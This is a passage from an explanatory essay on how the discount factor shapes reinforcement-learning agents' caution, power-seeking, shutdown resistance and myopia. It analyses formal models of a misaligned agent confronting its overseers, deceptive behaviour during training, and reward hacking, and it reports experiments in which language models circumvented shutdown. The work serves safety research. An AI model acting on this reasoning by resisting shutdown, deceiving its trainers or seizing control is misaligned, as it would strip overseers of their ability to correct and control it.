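| AdaGamma | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 29.4 ± 18.6 | 0.9989 |

The second row is the most direct test of discounting by doubt. The rule in that row lowered the cost, but had no effect on it when Wang and colleagues used the rule with PPO, another standard algorithm. AdaGamma had the lowest average cost with both algorithms, but did not bring it under the limit with either.

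The evidence for AdaGamma is weaker than it appears from these averages. With five seeds and such wide spreads, the difference of 23 in cost between the first and third rows is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 20. Replacing the five-step return with a 10-step or 20-step one raised the cost to between 56 and 58, so the gain disappeared.

A shorter horizon in dangerous states is also unlikely to explain the result. The learned factor averaged 0.9989, which gives a longer horizon than the fixed agent's and is so close to the maximum of 0.999 that the factor can hardly have varied between states. The long horizon does not explain the result either, because a fixed factor of 0.9989 gave a cost of 53.2. Wang and colleagues tried eight fixed factors with SAC, from 0.9 to 0.999, and the cost stayed between 46 and 54, so lowering a single discount factor did not make the agent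 safer on this task.

### Adding a constant to the rewards

Suppose a robot can stay in a region it knows well, where γ is 0.99, or move permanently into one it is unsure about, where γ is 0.5. The reward is the same at every step in both regions. The value of staying in a region forever is the reward per step divided by 1 − γ.

| Reward per step | Value of the known region | Value of the doubtful region | The robot's choice |
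|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 2 | Avoids the doubtful region |
| −1 | −100 | −2 | Rushes into the doubtful region |

The heavier discount is meant to make the robot wary, and it does when rewards are positive, because the robot has future rewards to lose. When rewards are negative, the discount makes future losses count for less, so the robot has a reason to enter the states where it applies.

The two rows differ only in that 2 has been subtracted from every reward. Under a constant discount factor this would not change the robot's behaviour. In general, adding a constant c to every reward changes the return by

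c × (1 + γ₀ + γ₀γ₁ + γ₀γ₁γ₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the total weight of all the steps. If γ is constant, the sum is the same whatever the agent does. If the agent can influence the discount factors it meets, a positive c gives it a reason to increase the sum, and a negative c a reason to decrease it. In Stachurski and Zhang's models the agent has no such influence, so the constant doesn't affect its choices there either.

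Designers commonly use negative rewards to represent energy, delay or distance from a planned path, and often give −1 per step to make an agent finish quickly. When rewards have mixed signs, the effect of changing the discount factor depends on the value of the next state. If that value is −20, lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.5 raises its contribution from −19.8 to −10.

A designer could make all the rewards positive by adding a large enough constant, but how cautious the robot is would then depend on the constant. With a reward of 1 per step in the known region, the robot enters the doubtful region only if the reward there is more than 50. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the original reward there would have to be more than 99. Pitis's equation implies that, to leave behaviour unchanged, the designer has to add k(1 − γ) to the reward in each state, where γ is that state's discount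 factor and k is the same everywhere. With k = 100, the designer would add 1 to each reward in the known region and 50 to each in the doubtful one.

A better repair is to state the worst case explicitly instead of letting it default to zero:

value = reward + γ(s) × value of the next state + (0.99 − γ(s)) × lowest possible value

If rewards cannot fall below 0, the lowest possible value is 0 and the regions are still worth 100 and 2 when the reward is 1. After the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, the lowest possible value is −200, the known region is worth −100 and the doubtful one is worth −198. The gap is 98 in both cases, so the robot still stays where it is. This calculation uses the worst-case equation from Hu and colleagues' analysis, with a separate probability of disaster for each state. The designer needs a reasonable estimate of the lowest value, because setting it too low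 would make the robot excessively cautious.

The problem affects AdaGamma less than a fixed rule because its network is trained to match observed returns. With a reward of −1 and a next state worth −50, a five-step return of −49 gives a factor of 0.96, while a worse return of −50.9 gives 0.998. The factor therefore rises when returns are worse, the opposite of what happens with positive values, and the estimate still moves in the right direction. On two standard control tasks with negative scores, Wang and colleagues found small improvements in three of four comparisons and a worse score in the fourth, but they did not measure safety.

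Yun and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their cut-off only to the safe-arrival value, where rewards are 0 or 1. The reward for the robot's main task is a negative tracking cost. If they had applied the cut-off to that reward, entering an unsafe state would have ended all future costs, and an agent following a difficult path could have increased its return by crashing.

### Episodes that end early

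Ordinary reinforcement learning agents face the same incentive whenever their actions can end an episode. Suppose a robot receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal 40 steps away, and falling off a ledge 3 steps away also ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, walking to the goal is worth about −33 and falling off the ledge about −3, so the robot falls. If the designer changes the reward to +1 per step, the robot avoids both the ledge and the goal.

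A penalty of more than about 31 for falling would make the robot walk to the goal. The penalty has to grow with the length of the journey, so one that is large enough for a short route may be too small for a longer one. An episode that always ends after a fixed number of steps creates no incentive to end it early, since the agent cannot shorten it.

The discount factor γ can be read as the chance that the agent survives each step. On this reading, moving from a region where γ is 0.99 to one where it is 0.5 raises the chance of stopping from 1% to 50% per step. An agent that expects only losses prefers the region where it is more likely to stop.

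### Missing probability as death

This incentive can arise even if nobody specifies a discount for danger or an ending. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter found it in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some of these programs run forever without producing another observation, and no general procedure can identify and remove them all. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

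Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that this is equivalent to the missing probability leading to an inescapable state with a reward of 0. If 10% of the probability is missing at a step, the agent values what follows at 90% of what it would otherwise be worth, much as if the discount factor were lower there.

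The sign of the reward has the same effect as before. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its true environment provably avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided another action has some value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The reward for death stays at 0 because it is implicit, and a designer can change it only by adding an explicit death state.

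An agent that has to learn about its environment also becomes overconfident that it will survive. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to a safe environment and to one that is identical except for a 10% chance of death at each step. After the agent survives 20 steps, the dangerous environment's weight falls to about 11%, because the chance of surviving that long was only 0.12 there and 1 in the safe environment. The agent can never observe its own death, which is the event that would correct it. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated chance of death on the path it follows eventually falls to zero, even if the true chance does not. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

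They suggest that designers could deliberately use negative rewards so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a difficult design problem.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should count as death. They know of no strong argument that the two coincide, since a program that stops making predictions may just be a poor hypothesis. On their alternative reading, the agent does not know what happens in the missing cases. It considers every way of filling them in and uses the one with the lowest expected return. They express this with the Choquet integral, which extends expected values to non-additive probabilities.

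One of their examples shows how the two readings differ. At every step, an agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but is missing half of its probability. Successive rewards have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The table gives the value of always choosing each action, before and after subtracting 3 from every reward.

| Reading of the missing probability | Rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
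|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Death | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |
| Ignorance | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Ignorance | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1.67 |

If missing probability means death, subtracting 3 from the rewards reverses the choice from action 1 to action 2. If it means ignorance, the agent prefers action 2 with or without the subtraction. Its worst case is receiving the lowest reward forever, and the value of that case shifts with the rewards, as in the repair above.

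Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings give the same values if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst case is then a reward of 0 forever. If rewards can be negative, the values can differ, and only the death reading makes the agent seek out missing probability.

They do not claim that assuming the worst is justified. An agent could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, in effect ignoring the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions. In the example, this would give action 2 a value of 2 with the original rewards, as if none of its probability were missing.

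## How the horizon affects power-seeking and resistance to shutdown

An agent that expects positive rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off, while one that expects only negative rewards has a reason to seek it. Designers often don't know which reward function an agent will end up pursuing, but they can still ask which actions most reward functions favour. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, under certain conditions, most reward functions favour keeping options open and staying switched on. How far a lower γ would reduce these tendencies depends on which of these results require a long horizon.

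### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals. In their framework the agent receives a reward R(s) at each step it spends in state s. They start from a probability distribution over reward functions and define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the state under the best policy for a given reward function, and the average runs over all the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s now, which the agent can't change. The factor in front turns the rest into an average reward per step, so POWER can be compared across discount factors.

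Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 0.5, the average reward. A state from which the agent can move to any one of three such states has a POWER of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. One action is more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

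The result depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, shutdown is the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function, shuffle which state gets which reward, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if at least as many shuffled versions favour it as favour the other. The count gives every shuffled version the same weight, although designers try to choose good reward functions and training may be far more likely to produce some versions than others.

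### Which results need a long horizon

At every γ from 0 to 1 and for most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much POWER, and an action that keeps more options open tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal. Both results require the futures available after one action to contain an exact copy of those available after the other, with the states relabelled but the timing unchanged. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have this symmetry.

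"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" has its more widely applicable results for γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future and ignores temporary rewards. Its choices then depend only on where it can end up, such as a state it can stay in or a cycle it can repeat. Agents tend to go to the part of the environment with more of these long-run outcomes. Shutdown is a single permanent state, so an agent with several alternatives tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

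Part of this carries over to discount factors just below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether such an action is also more likely to be optimal at these values of γ. They conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

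These results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. Even in these environments, seeking POWER can be suboptimal for most reward functions, because POWER is an average that a few very high values can raise. The theorems cover only one agent, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

### A choice between one future and three

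Suppose an agent can either move to a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or move to a junction and from there to one of three permanent states. Rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Write A for the reward in the shutdown state, J for the reward at the junction, and M for the highest reward among the three permanent states. Avoiding shutdown is better if

(1 − γ)J + γM > A

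At γ = 0, the inequality compares J with A, so the agent avoids shutdown half the time. As γ approaches 1, it approaches a comparison of M with A. Each of the four permanent states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability of avoiding shutdown approaches 3/4. For values of γ in between, the probability is 1/2 + γ/4, because A is uniform and the left-hand side averages 1/2 + γ/4. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore reduces the probability only from 74.8% to 72.5%.

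In this example, the junction has a POWER of 0.75 and the shutdown state has 0.5 at every discount factor γ. At γ = 0, the agent is no more likely to choose the junction than the shutdown state, even though it would have more POWER at the junction.

The every-γ theorem does not apply to this example, because the agent spends a step at the junction but reaches shutdown directly. Adding a waiting room before shutdown makes the timing match. The theorem then guarantees that, at any γ, going to the junction is at least as likely to be optimal as heading for shutdown. At γ = 0.5, the waiting room raises the probability that going to the junction is optimal from 62.5% to 67.5%.

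The horizon matters more when the agent must wait longer to benefit from control. In the original example, suppose the agent must pass through k states that offer no choices before it can pick one of the three permanent states. The probability that it avoids shutdown becomes 1/2 + γᵏ/4.

| Steps before the choice | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 58.7% | 72.6% |
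| 50 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 65.1% |

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves a matching formula for POWER. When rewards are independent, a chain of forced moves brings POWER closer to the average reward, and the options at the end of the chain are weighted by γ raised to the number of moves. A planning discount factor of 0.9 would therefore almost remove the advantage of a scheme that yields reward after 50 steps, but would reduce it only slightly for one that yields reward at the next step.

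With more options, the agent's tendency to avoid shutdown is also harder to remove by lowering γ. With 1,000 permanent states one step beyond the junction, the probability of avoiding shutdown is about 95% at γ = 0.9 and 75% at γ = 0.5. It falls to 60% when γ is about 0.2, an effective horizon of 1.25 steps.

### Different horizons favour different kinds of power

Turner's thesis shows that the horizon also determines which states count as powerful. At γ = 0, POWER depends only on the states the agent can reach in one step. With independent rewards in a deterministic environment, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, the agent never gains POWER by moving to another state it can be sure of reaching, so staying put, where possible, is at least as POWER-seeking as any such move.

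For example, suppose an agent is in a hall where it can remain for as long as it likes. It can leave through a lobby or through a tunnel. The lobby has five doors, each opening into a different room, but every room leads to the same permanent dead end. The tunnel has one exit, which leads to a junction with three permanent states. With uniform rewards, the POWER of each place is:

| | Hall | Lobby | Tunnel |
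|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| γ approaching 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

From the lobby, the agent has the most options for its next step but the least choice of where to end up. The lobby's POWER is higher than the tunnel's when γ is below about 0.57 and lower above that. At γ = 1, the hall has the most POWER because the agent can eventually go anywhere from there and delayed rewards aren't discounted.

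Staying put can be harmful because it includes refusing to enter an irreversible shutdown state. If every state can reach every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1, so an agent's POWER changes only when it makes a move it can't undo. Turner's result also requires that the agent be certain of reaching the new state. If a move could lead by chance to a state with either high or low POWER, the agent can end up with more POWER than it started with.

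An agent with more POWER available will not necessarily tend to take it. At γ = 0, in a deterministic environment with independent rewards, every action is equally likely to be optimal. This changes once γ is above 0. If the agent has to leave the hall, the lobby is the better choice for about 53% of reward functions at γ = 0.1, while the tunnel is better for 75% as γ approaches 1. Lowering γ weakens the preference for lasting options but can also create a slight preference for immediate ones. For a software agent, these might be access to more tools or accounts, which could worry a designer as much as a slower accumulation of control.

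The equality at γ = 0 can also fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action leads to state A, another leads to state B, and a third is an even gamble between B and C. With uniform rewards, these actions are optimal for 42%, 33% and 25% of reward functions, respectively.

For some goals, lowering γ has no effect. Turner proves that if the environment is deterministic and only one state gives a reward, the same policies are optimal at every γ between 0 and 1. The agent takes the shortest route to that state and stays there if it can. If the shortest route involves disabling an off switch, the agent disables it whether γ is 0.1 or 0.99. When outcomes are random, γ can matter, but a lower value may favour a quicker, riskier route.

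### A model of when an agent confronts its overseers

Turner and colleagues count reward functions but do not calculate how much a particular agent would gain by resisting. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates this gain for a misaligned agent, meaning one whose reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering people.

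The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step while it runs. As long as people control it, they shut it down with probability p per step, after which it receives nothing. At any time it can confront them, which always succeeds. Confrontation has a one-off cost C and uses up the reward for that step, but afterwards the agent receives 1 per step forever with no risk of shutdown. The two values are

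value of cooperating = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

value of confronting = −C + γ/(1 − γ)

The first formula is an ordinary discounted value in which the chance of surviving each step lowers the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − p). By confronting, the agent gets rid of the part of the discount that comes from the risk of shutdown. It does so if C is below

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The table gives this limit, measured in steps of reward, for two shutdown probabilities.

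| γ | Limit with a 1% chance of shutdown per step | Limit with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never confronts | Never confronts |
| 0.9 | Never confronts | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.99 | 48.7 | 89.8 |
| 0.999 | 908 | 989 |

The limit rises with γ because the agent gives more weight to the future it would secure. It rises with p because more frequent shutdowns make cooperation worth less, which gives the agent a stronger reason to resist. If the only penalty for confrontation is the lost step, the agent confronts when γ is above 1/(1 + √p). This threshold is about 0.91 for a 1% chance of shutdown and 0.76 for a 10% chance.

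The thresholds exist only because confrontation uses up a step, which weakens their apparent support for using a short horizon as a safety measure. If the agent could keep earning its reward while taking control, confrontation would be worth 1/(1 − γ) − C. With C = 0, an agent with any γ above 0 would confront. At γ = 0.5 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it would give up as much as 0.18 steps of reward to do so. In this model, a short horizon protects people only against takeovers that require the agent to give up a noticeable amount of reward.

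Guaranteed success is another strong assumption. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, that C = 0, and that a cooperating agent has a 1% chance of being shut down at each step. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its probability of success is at least 88% at γ = 0.95, 51% at γ = 0.99 and 9% at γ = 0.999. The possibility of failure therefore deters short-sighted agents much more than very far-sighted ones.

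The model also assumes that p stays the same however well the agent behaves. If people never shut down a cooperating agent, an agent that confronts them loses C plus one step of reward at every γ, so even an extremely patient agent cooperates. The reward for running also has to be positive, or the agent would have no reason to keep itself running longer.

Saklakov also claims more generally that almost every reward function gives a misaligned agent a reason to avoid shutdown. He bases this on Turner and colleagues' theorems, but their result is weaker. In the example with one shutdown state and three alternatives, a quarter of reward functions favour shutdown even as γ approaches 1. The fraction shrinks as the number of alternatives grows, but these reward functions are not the negligible exceptions that Saklakov describes. The confrontation model excludes them by assumption, since shutdown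 is worth 0 and running is worth 1 per step.

In the last part of the analysis, people can either trust the agent or shut it down pre-emptively. If the agent would lose by confronting them, trust and cooperation can be a stable outcome, since neither side gains by changing its behaviour. If the agent would gain, people who understand its incentives shut it down. Saklakov draws the same conclusion for an agent that would neither gain nor lose, but such an agent has no reason to abandon cooperation, so mutual trust can still be an equilibrium.

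Saklakov makes an aligned agent cooperate by giving it a penalty for confrontation that outweighs the gain. The formula implies that a low enough γ would also make a misaligned agent cooperate. That cooperation would be fragile, because an easier method of takeover or a higher chance of shutdown could reverse the agent's choice without any change in its goals.

### Why patience makes an agent harder to shut down

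Saklakov's result requires a particular reward function. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, argues from much more general premises that "patience trades off against shutdownability". The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley models an agent that has already been trained and asks what follows from its preferences.

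The theorem about patience has five premises:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
2. A number, its utility, measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. The agent is indifferent between two histories that have the same utilities and the same time of shutdown.
3. For any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. This is called completeness.
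4. Preferences are transitive, so an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
5. The agent is patient in at least some cases. It would give up some utility early for a large enough gain later, and it would turn down the same amount of extra utility early if the later loss were large enough.

Suppose the agent's job is to discover facts, and its utility at each step is the number it discovers. Write (50, 101) for a history with 50 facts at the first step, 101 at the second and nothing more to discover after that. A patient agent might have these preferences:

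(0, 202) is better than (50, 101), which is better than (100, 0)

In (50, shutdown), someone presses the button after the first step. By completeness, the agent either prefers one of (50, 101) and (50, shutdown) to the other or is indifferent between them. If it prefers (50, 101) or is indifferent, transitivity implies that it prefers (0, 202) to (50, shutdown), so it would give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown and have the better second step. If it prefers (50, shutdown), it also prefers that to (100, 0), so it would give up 50 facts to be shut down instead of continuing with nothing to discover. In either case, it would give up facts to influence the button.

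The more patient an agent is, the more it would give up to avoid shutdown. An agent with discount factor γ has the preferences above if 101γ is more than 50, or γ is above about 0.495. For 101 extra facts at the second step, it would give up as many as 90 at the first step with γ = 0.9, and 99 with γ = 0.99. If continuing meant discovering 100 facts at every later step, it would give up to 900 facts to avoid shutdown with γ = 0.9, and up to 9,900 with γ = 0.99.

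The theorem is about which histories the agent prefers. Whether the agent interferes with the button also depends on whether it can do so by giving up fewer facts than it is willing to lose. An agent that would give up 900 facts might have no way of reaching the button, or it might be able to disable the button by giving up one fact.

Another of Thornley's theorems covers agents that can interfere with the shutdown button without giving anything up. If such an agent looks at least one step ahead, cares only about the outcomes of manipulating the button and satisfies a few standard conditions on preferences, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed when it prefers the button unpressed. If it prefers the button pressed, it will try to cause that. The theorem does not require much patience. Similarly, Saklakov's agent confronts at any γ above 0 when it gives up nothing by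 doing so. In both models, a lower γ reduces how much the agent would sacrifice to influence shutdown but does not remove its preference about shutdown.

Thornley considers training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward and finds the idea promising. The extreme version is to train an agent only on immediate reward. But patience is part of what makes an agent useful. Each step corresponds to one action, so an agent that cared only about the next step could hardly carry out a plan. According to Thornley, the practical question is whether people can ensure that manipulating the shutdown button always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept. Lowering γ reduces the sacrifice they have to impose, but they would still need to find the method of interference that requires the least sacrifice from the agent.

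### Objections to the shutdown theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that the theorems follow from their premises but doubts that they apply to the most important case, in which an agent's actions are about to cause a catastrophe and its overseers have asked it to stop. Thorstad mainly objects to Thornley's theorem about free interference, but some of the objections also affect the argument about patience.

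The theorem describes what an agent does before anyone asks it to shut down. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change the agent's choice because it is evidence that continuing may have terrible consequences, and because an agent that cares about human preferences may object to ignoring it. Many agents that would otherwise prefer to keep running would then prefer to shut down.

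If this is right, the theorem still implies that a patient agent would make sacrifices to influence whether the button is pressed, but after a credible warning it would make them to bring about its own shutdown. That is a failure under Thornley's definition of the problem. Thorstad drops the requirement that agents never cause shutdown, since causing it may be desirable when the alternative is a catastrophe.

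A short horizon could even make the warning less effective. Suppose the overseers warn that continuing will cause a disaster in 100 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives that disaster a weight of 0.37, while one with γ = 0.9 gives it a weight of about 0.00003. If both agents care about the disaster, the more patient one has much more reason to comply. Patience does not help if the agent does not care about the harm or does not believe the warning. Thornley's argument remains strongest for such agents, and Thorstad argues that one must show separately that they would exist.

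Thorstad raises a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramár that depends directly on γ. Their agent reaches a situation that never came up in training, where it can either shut down or move to other unfamiliar states. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to means that shutdown is no longer optimal if γ is high enough. If there are many such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has many swapped versions that favour survival.

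Krakovna and Kramár's conclusion that a trained agent will probably resist shutdown also depends on assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad considers this implausible, because agents learn general features of situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even though albino snakes never appeared in its training. The same objection applies to treating Turner and colleagues' counts as probabilities. A high γ makes more of the possible reward functions favour survival, but it does not determine which one an agent learns.

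Experiments with language models show that resistance to shutdown doesn't require a distant payoff. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, even though only a few more maths problems were at stake in the task.

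These models are now more than a year old, and their behaviour depended heavily on the instructions. Telling them to comply reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions specified exactly how to allow the shutdown. Much of the original resistance may therefore have come from ambiguity about which instruction took priority, and a lower discount factor would not resolve that ambiguity.

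Thorstad's final objection is that preventing resistance to shutdown can make an agent perform worse. Thornley and others have explored agents that violate completeness by having no preference between histories of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on small grids, where they learned to collect coins efficiently for any given episode length while choosing the length almost at random. In Thorstad's example, pressing a button extends an episode from two steps to five, which lets the agent collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent that is neutral about length presses it only about half the time, however many coins it would gain.

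Lowering γ does not stop the agent from pressing the button if the extra coins are close enough. It also makes the agent worse at every task with a distant reward, including tasks where it cannot affect when it shuts down.

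## Myopic training and the incentives it removes

Training an agent only on immediate reward, the extreme option that Thornley mentions, is called myopic training and amounts to setting γ to 0. It interests safety researchers because many of the plans they worry about involve giving something up now for a later gain. An agent might spend several steps blocking a camera so that it can collect undeserved reward afterwards, or behave well during training so that its developers deploy it. If only immediate reward reinforces an action, the later gain does not reinforce the first step of such a plan. But myopic training does not necessarily produce a short-sighted agent.

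### Short-sighted training, motives and abilities

Myopic training refers to how a developer rewards an agent. An agent has myopic motives if it cares only about the present step, even when it can foresee later ones. An agent may also be unable to plan ahead, whatever it cares about. For example, a chess player who sees ten moves ahead but cares only about capturing a piece on this move has myopic motives but is able to plan.

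*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online post about AI safety, calls the short-sighted motive "myopic cognition" and warns that myopic training is not enough to produce it. Training responds to what the agent does, regardless of its motive. Suppose a certain answer earns a reward of 1. An agent that cares only about present reward gives that answer, but an agent with a long-term goal may give it too, because it expects its developers to alter it otherwise. Training at γ = 0 reinforces both equally, and they may behave very differently once training ends.

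Myopic training can also produce behaviour that works over long periods without any far-sighted motive. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out in a post that a model trained to predict the next word can write whole paragraphs because it imitates people who were planning ahead.

### The safety case for a myopic imitator

*Open Problems with Myopia* bases its safety case on this kind of imitation. At each step, the agent tries to do what a human would do. If the human would be following a long plan, the agent's actions add up to that plan, but the agent does not optimize for the plan's success and has no reason to make its later work easier. Suppose faithful imitation scores 10 now and 5 later, while handing a human an oversimplified plan scores 8 now and 10 later, because the human's next actions will be easier to imitate. An agent that maximized the total score would hand over the simple plan,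 for 18 points instead of 15, but a myopic agent would imitate faithfully because that scores higher now.

The argument assumes that the human acts safely and that the agent imitates well. An agent that sees someone buying paperclips might infer that people want as many paperclips as possible, and myopia would not correct that mistake. A myopic imitator of a far-sighted agent with harmful plans would carry out those plans one step at a time.

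The post's main concern is deception, which it treats as giving up reward now for more reward later. It tests for this with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press the button, while an agent that doesn't is giving up reward now for more later, as a deceptive agent would.

An agent that cares only about the current episode can still hold back. It may believe that the agents in earlier episodes reason exactly as it does, so that its own choice is evidence about theirs. If they all press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none press, each gets 0, so holding back looks better by 9 even counting only the current episode. This reasoning is called superrationality.

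Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step expects to lose more than the 1 it gains. In practice, an agent might be unsure whether it is in training or deployed, and behave deceptively because of what it would gain if it were deployed.

An agent can also be myopic about the wrong goal. For example, an agent that cares only about not pressing the button in the current episode never presses it. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic cannot guarantee that it is safe. According to the post, one troubling goal, doing well at the training process itself, is unlikely to arise because it is more complicated than most training objectives.

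One proposed remedy is to build agents that ignore arguments from similarity or from uncertainty about their own situation. Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions only by what they cause, meets most of the requirements. But an agent using it would have a reason to change its decision theory, because other theories do better in many of these problems. According to a comment on the post, ordinary training of individual actions already discourages this kind of cooperation, while selection among whole policies might encourage it.

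### Learners that invested in their own future

Experiments had already shown this effect of selection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that can influence their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender meant to predict what its users will click on could raise its accuracy by driving away unpredictable users or narrowing people's interests. A learner that ignores the future should have no reason to do this.

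They tested whether learners with γ = 0 really ignore the future, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating reduces the current reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the next, so it increases the discounted return only if γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step and one that always defects receives −0.5, but at γ = 0 the agent should defect. A learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

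REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, passed the test at γ = 0. It often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. Each learner still used γ = 0, but the selection process favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent selection.

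The learners could fail even when selection happened after every step and used only the latest reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to get 0, while a habitual defector tends to get −0.5. Selecting for the latest reward therefore favours cooperators.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, failed in three of five runs with γ = 0, cooperating 80–90% of the time even though there was no selection among learners. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would have an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so its experience of each action comes mostly from periods when it had just taken that same action. This lowers the estimate for defecting and raises the one for cooperating, until the two are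 sometimes about equal.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When one learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and frequent selection.

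Context swapping did not work in the simulated news recommender. Population-based training improved accuracy faster there, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. These experiments were small, but a company that compares several versions of a recommender over months and keeps the best one also selects among policies. That selection could favour versions that change their users, even if the company trained each one with γ = 0.

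### Putting the foresight into the reward

Even if training at γ = 0 does produce a short-sighted agent, that agent will be poor at tasks with distant rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the short horizon and still train an agent for long tasks. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two objectives are

ordinary training: immediate reward + expected discounted later rewards

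MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or another AI system, and may study the action at length or ask the agent to explain it. The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The agent therefore learns to prepare for the future only in ways the overseer can recognise as useful.

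MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. The overseer does not have to detect the strategy, as long as its first step doesn't look more useful than an honest alternative.

Being myopic doesn't make the agent perform worse if the approval equals the best achievable future value, because by the Bellman equation, maximizing the MONA objective then gives an optimal policy. If the approval instead equals the value of letting an expert take over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose the expert's own next action would lead to a total reward of 6, while another action followed by the expert's policy would lead to 8. An agent trained to imitate the expert takes the first action, while a MONA agent takes the second.

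### The theorem on control incentives

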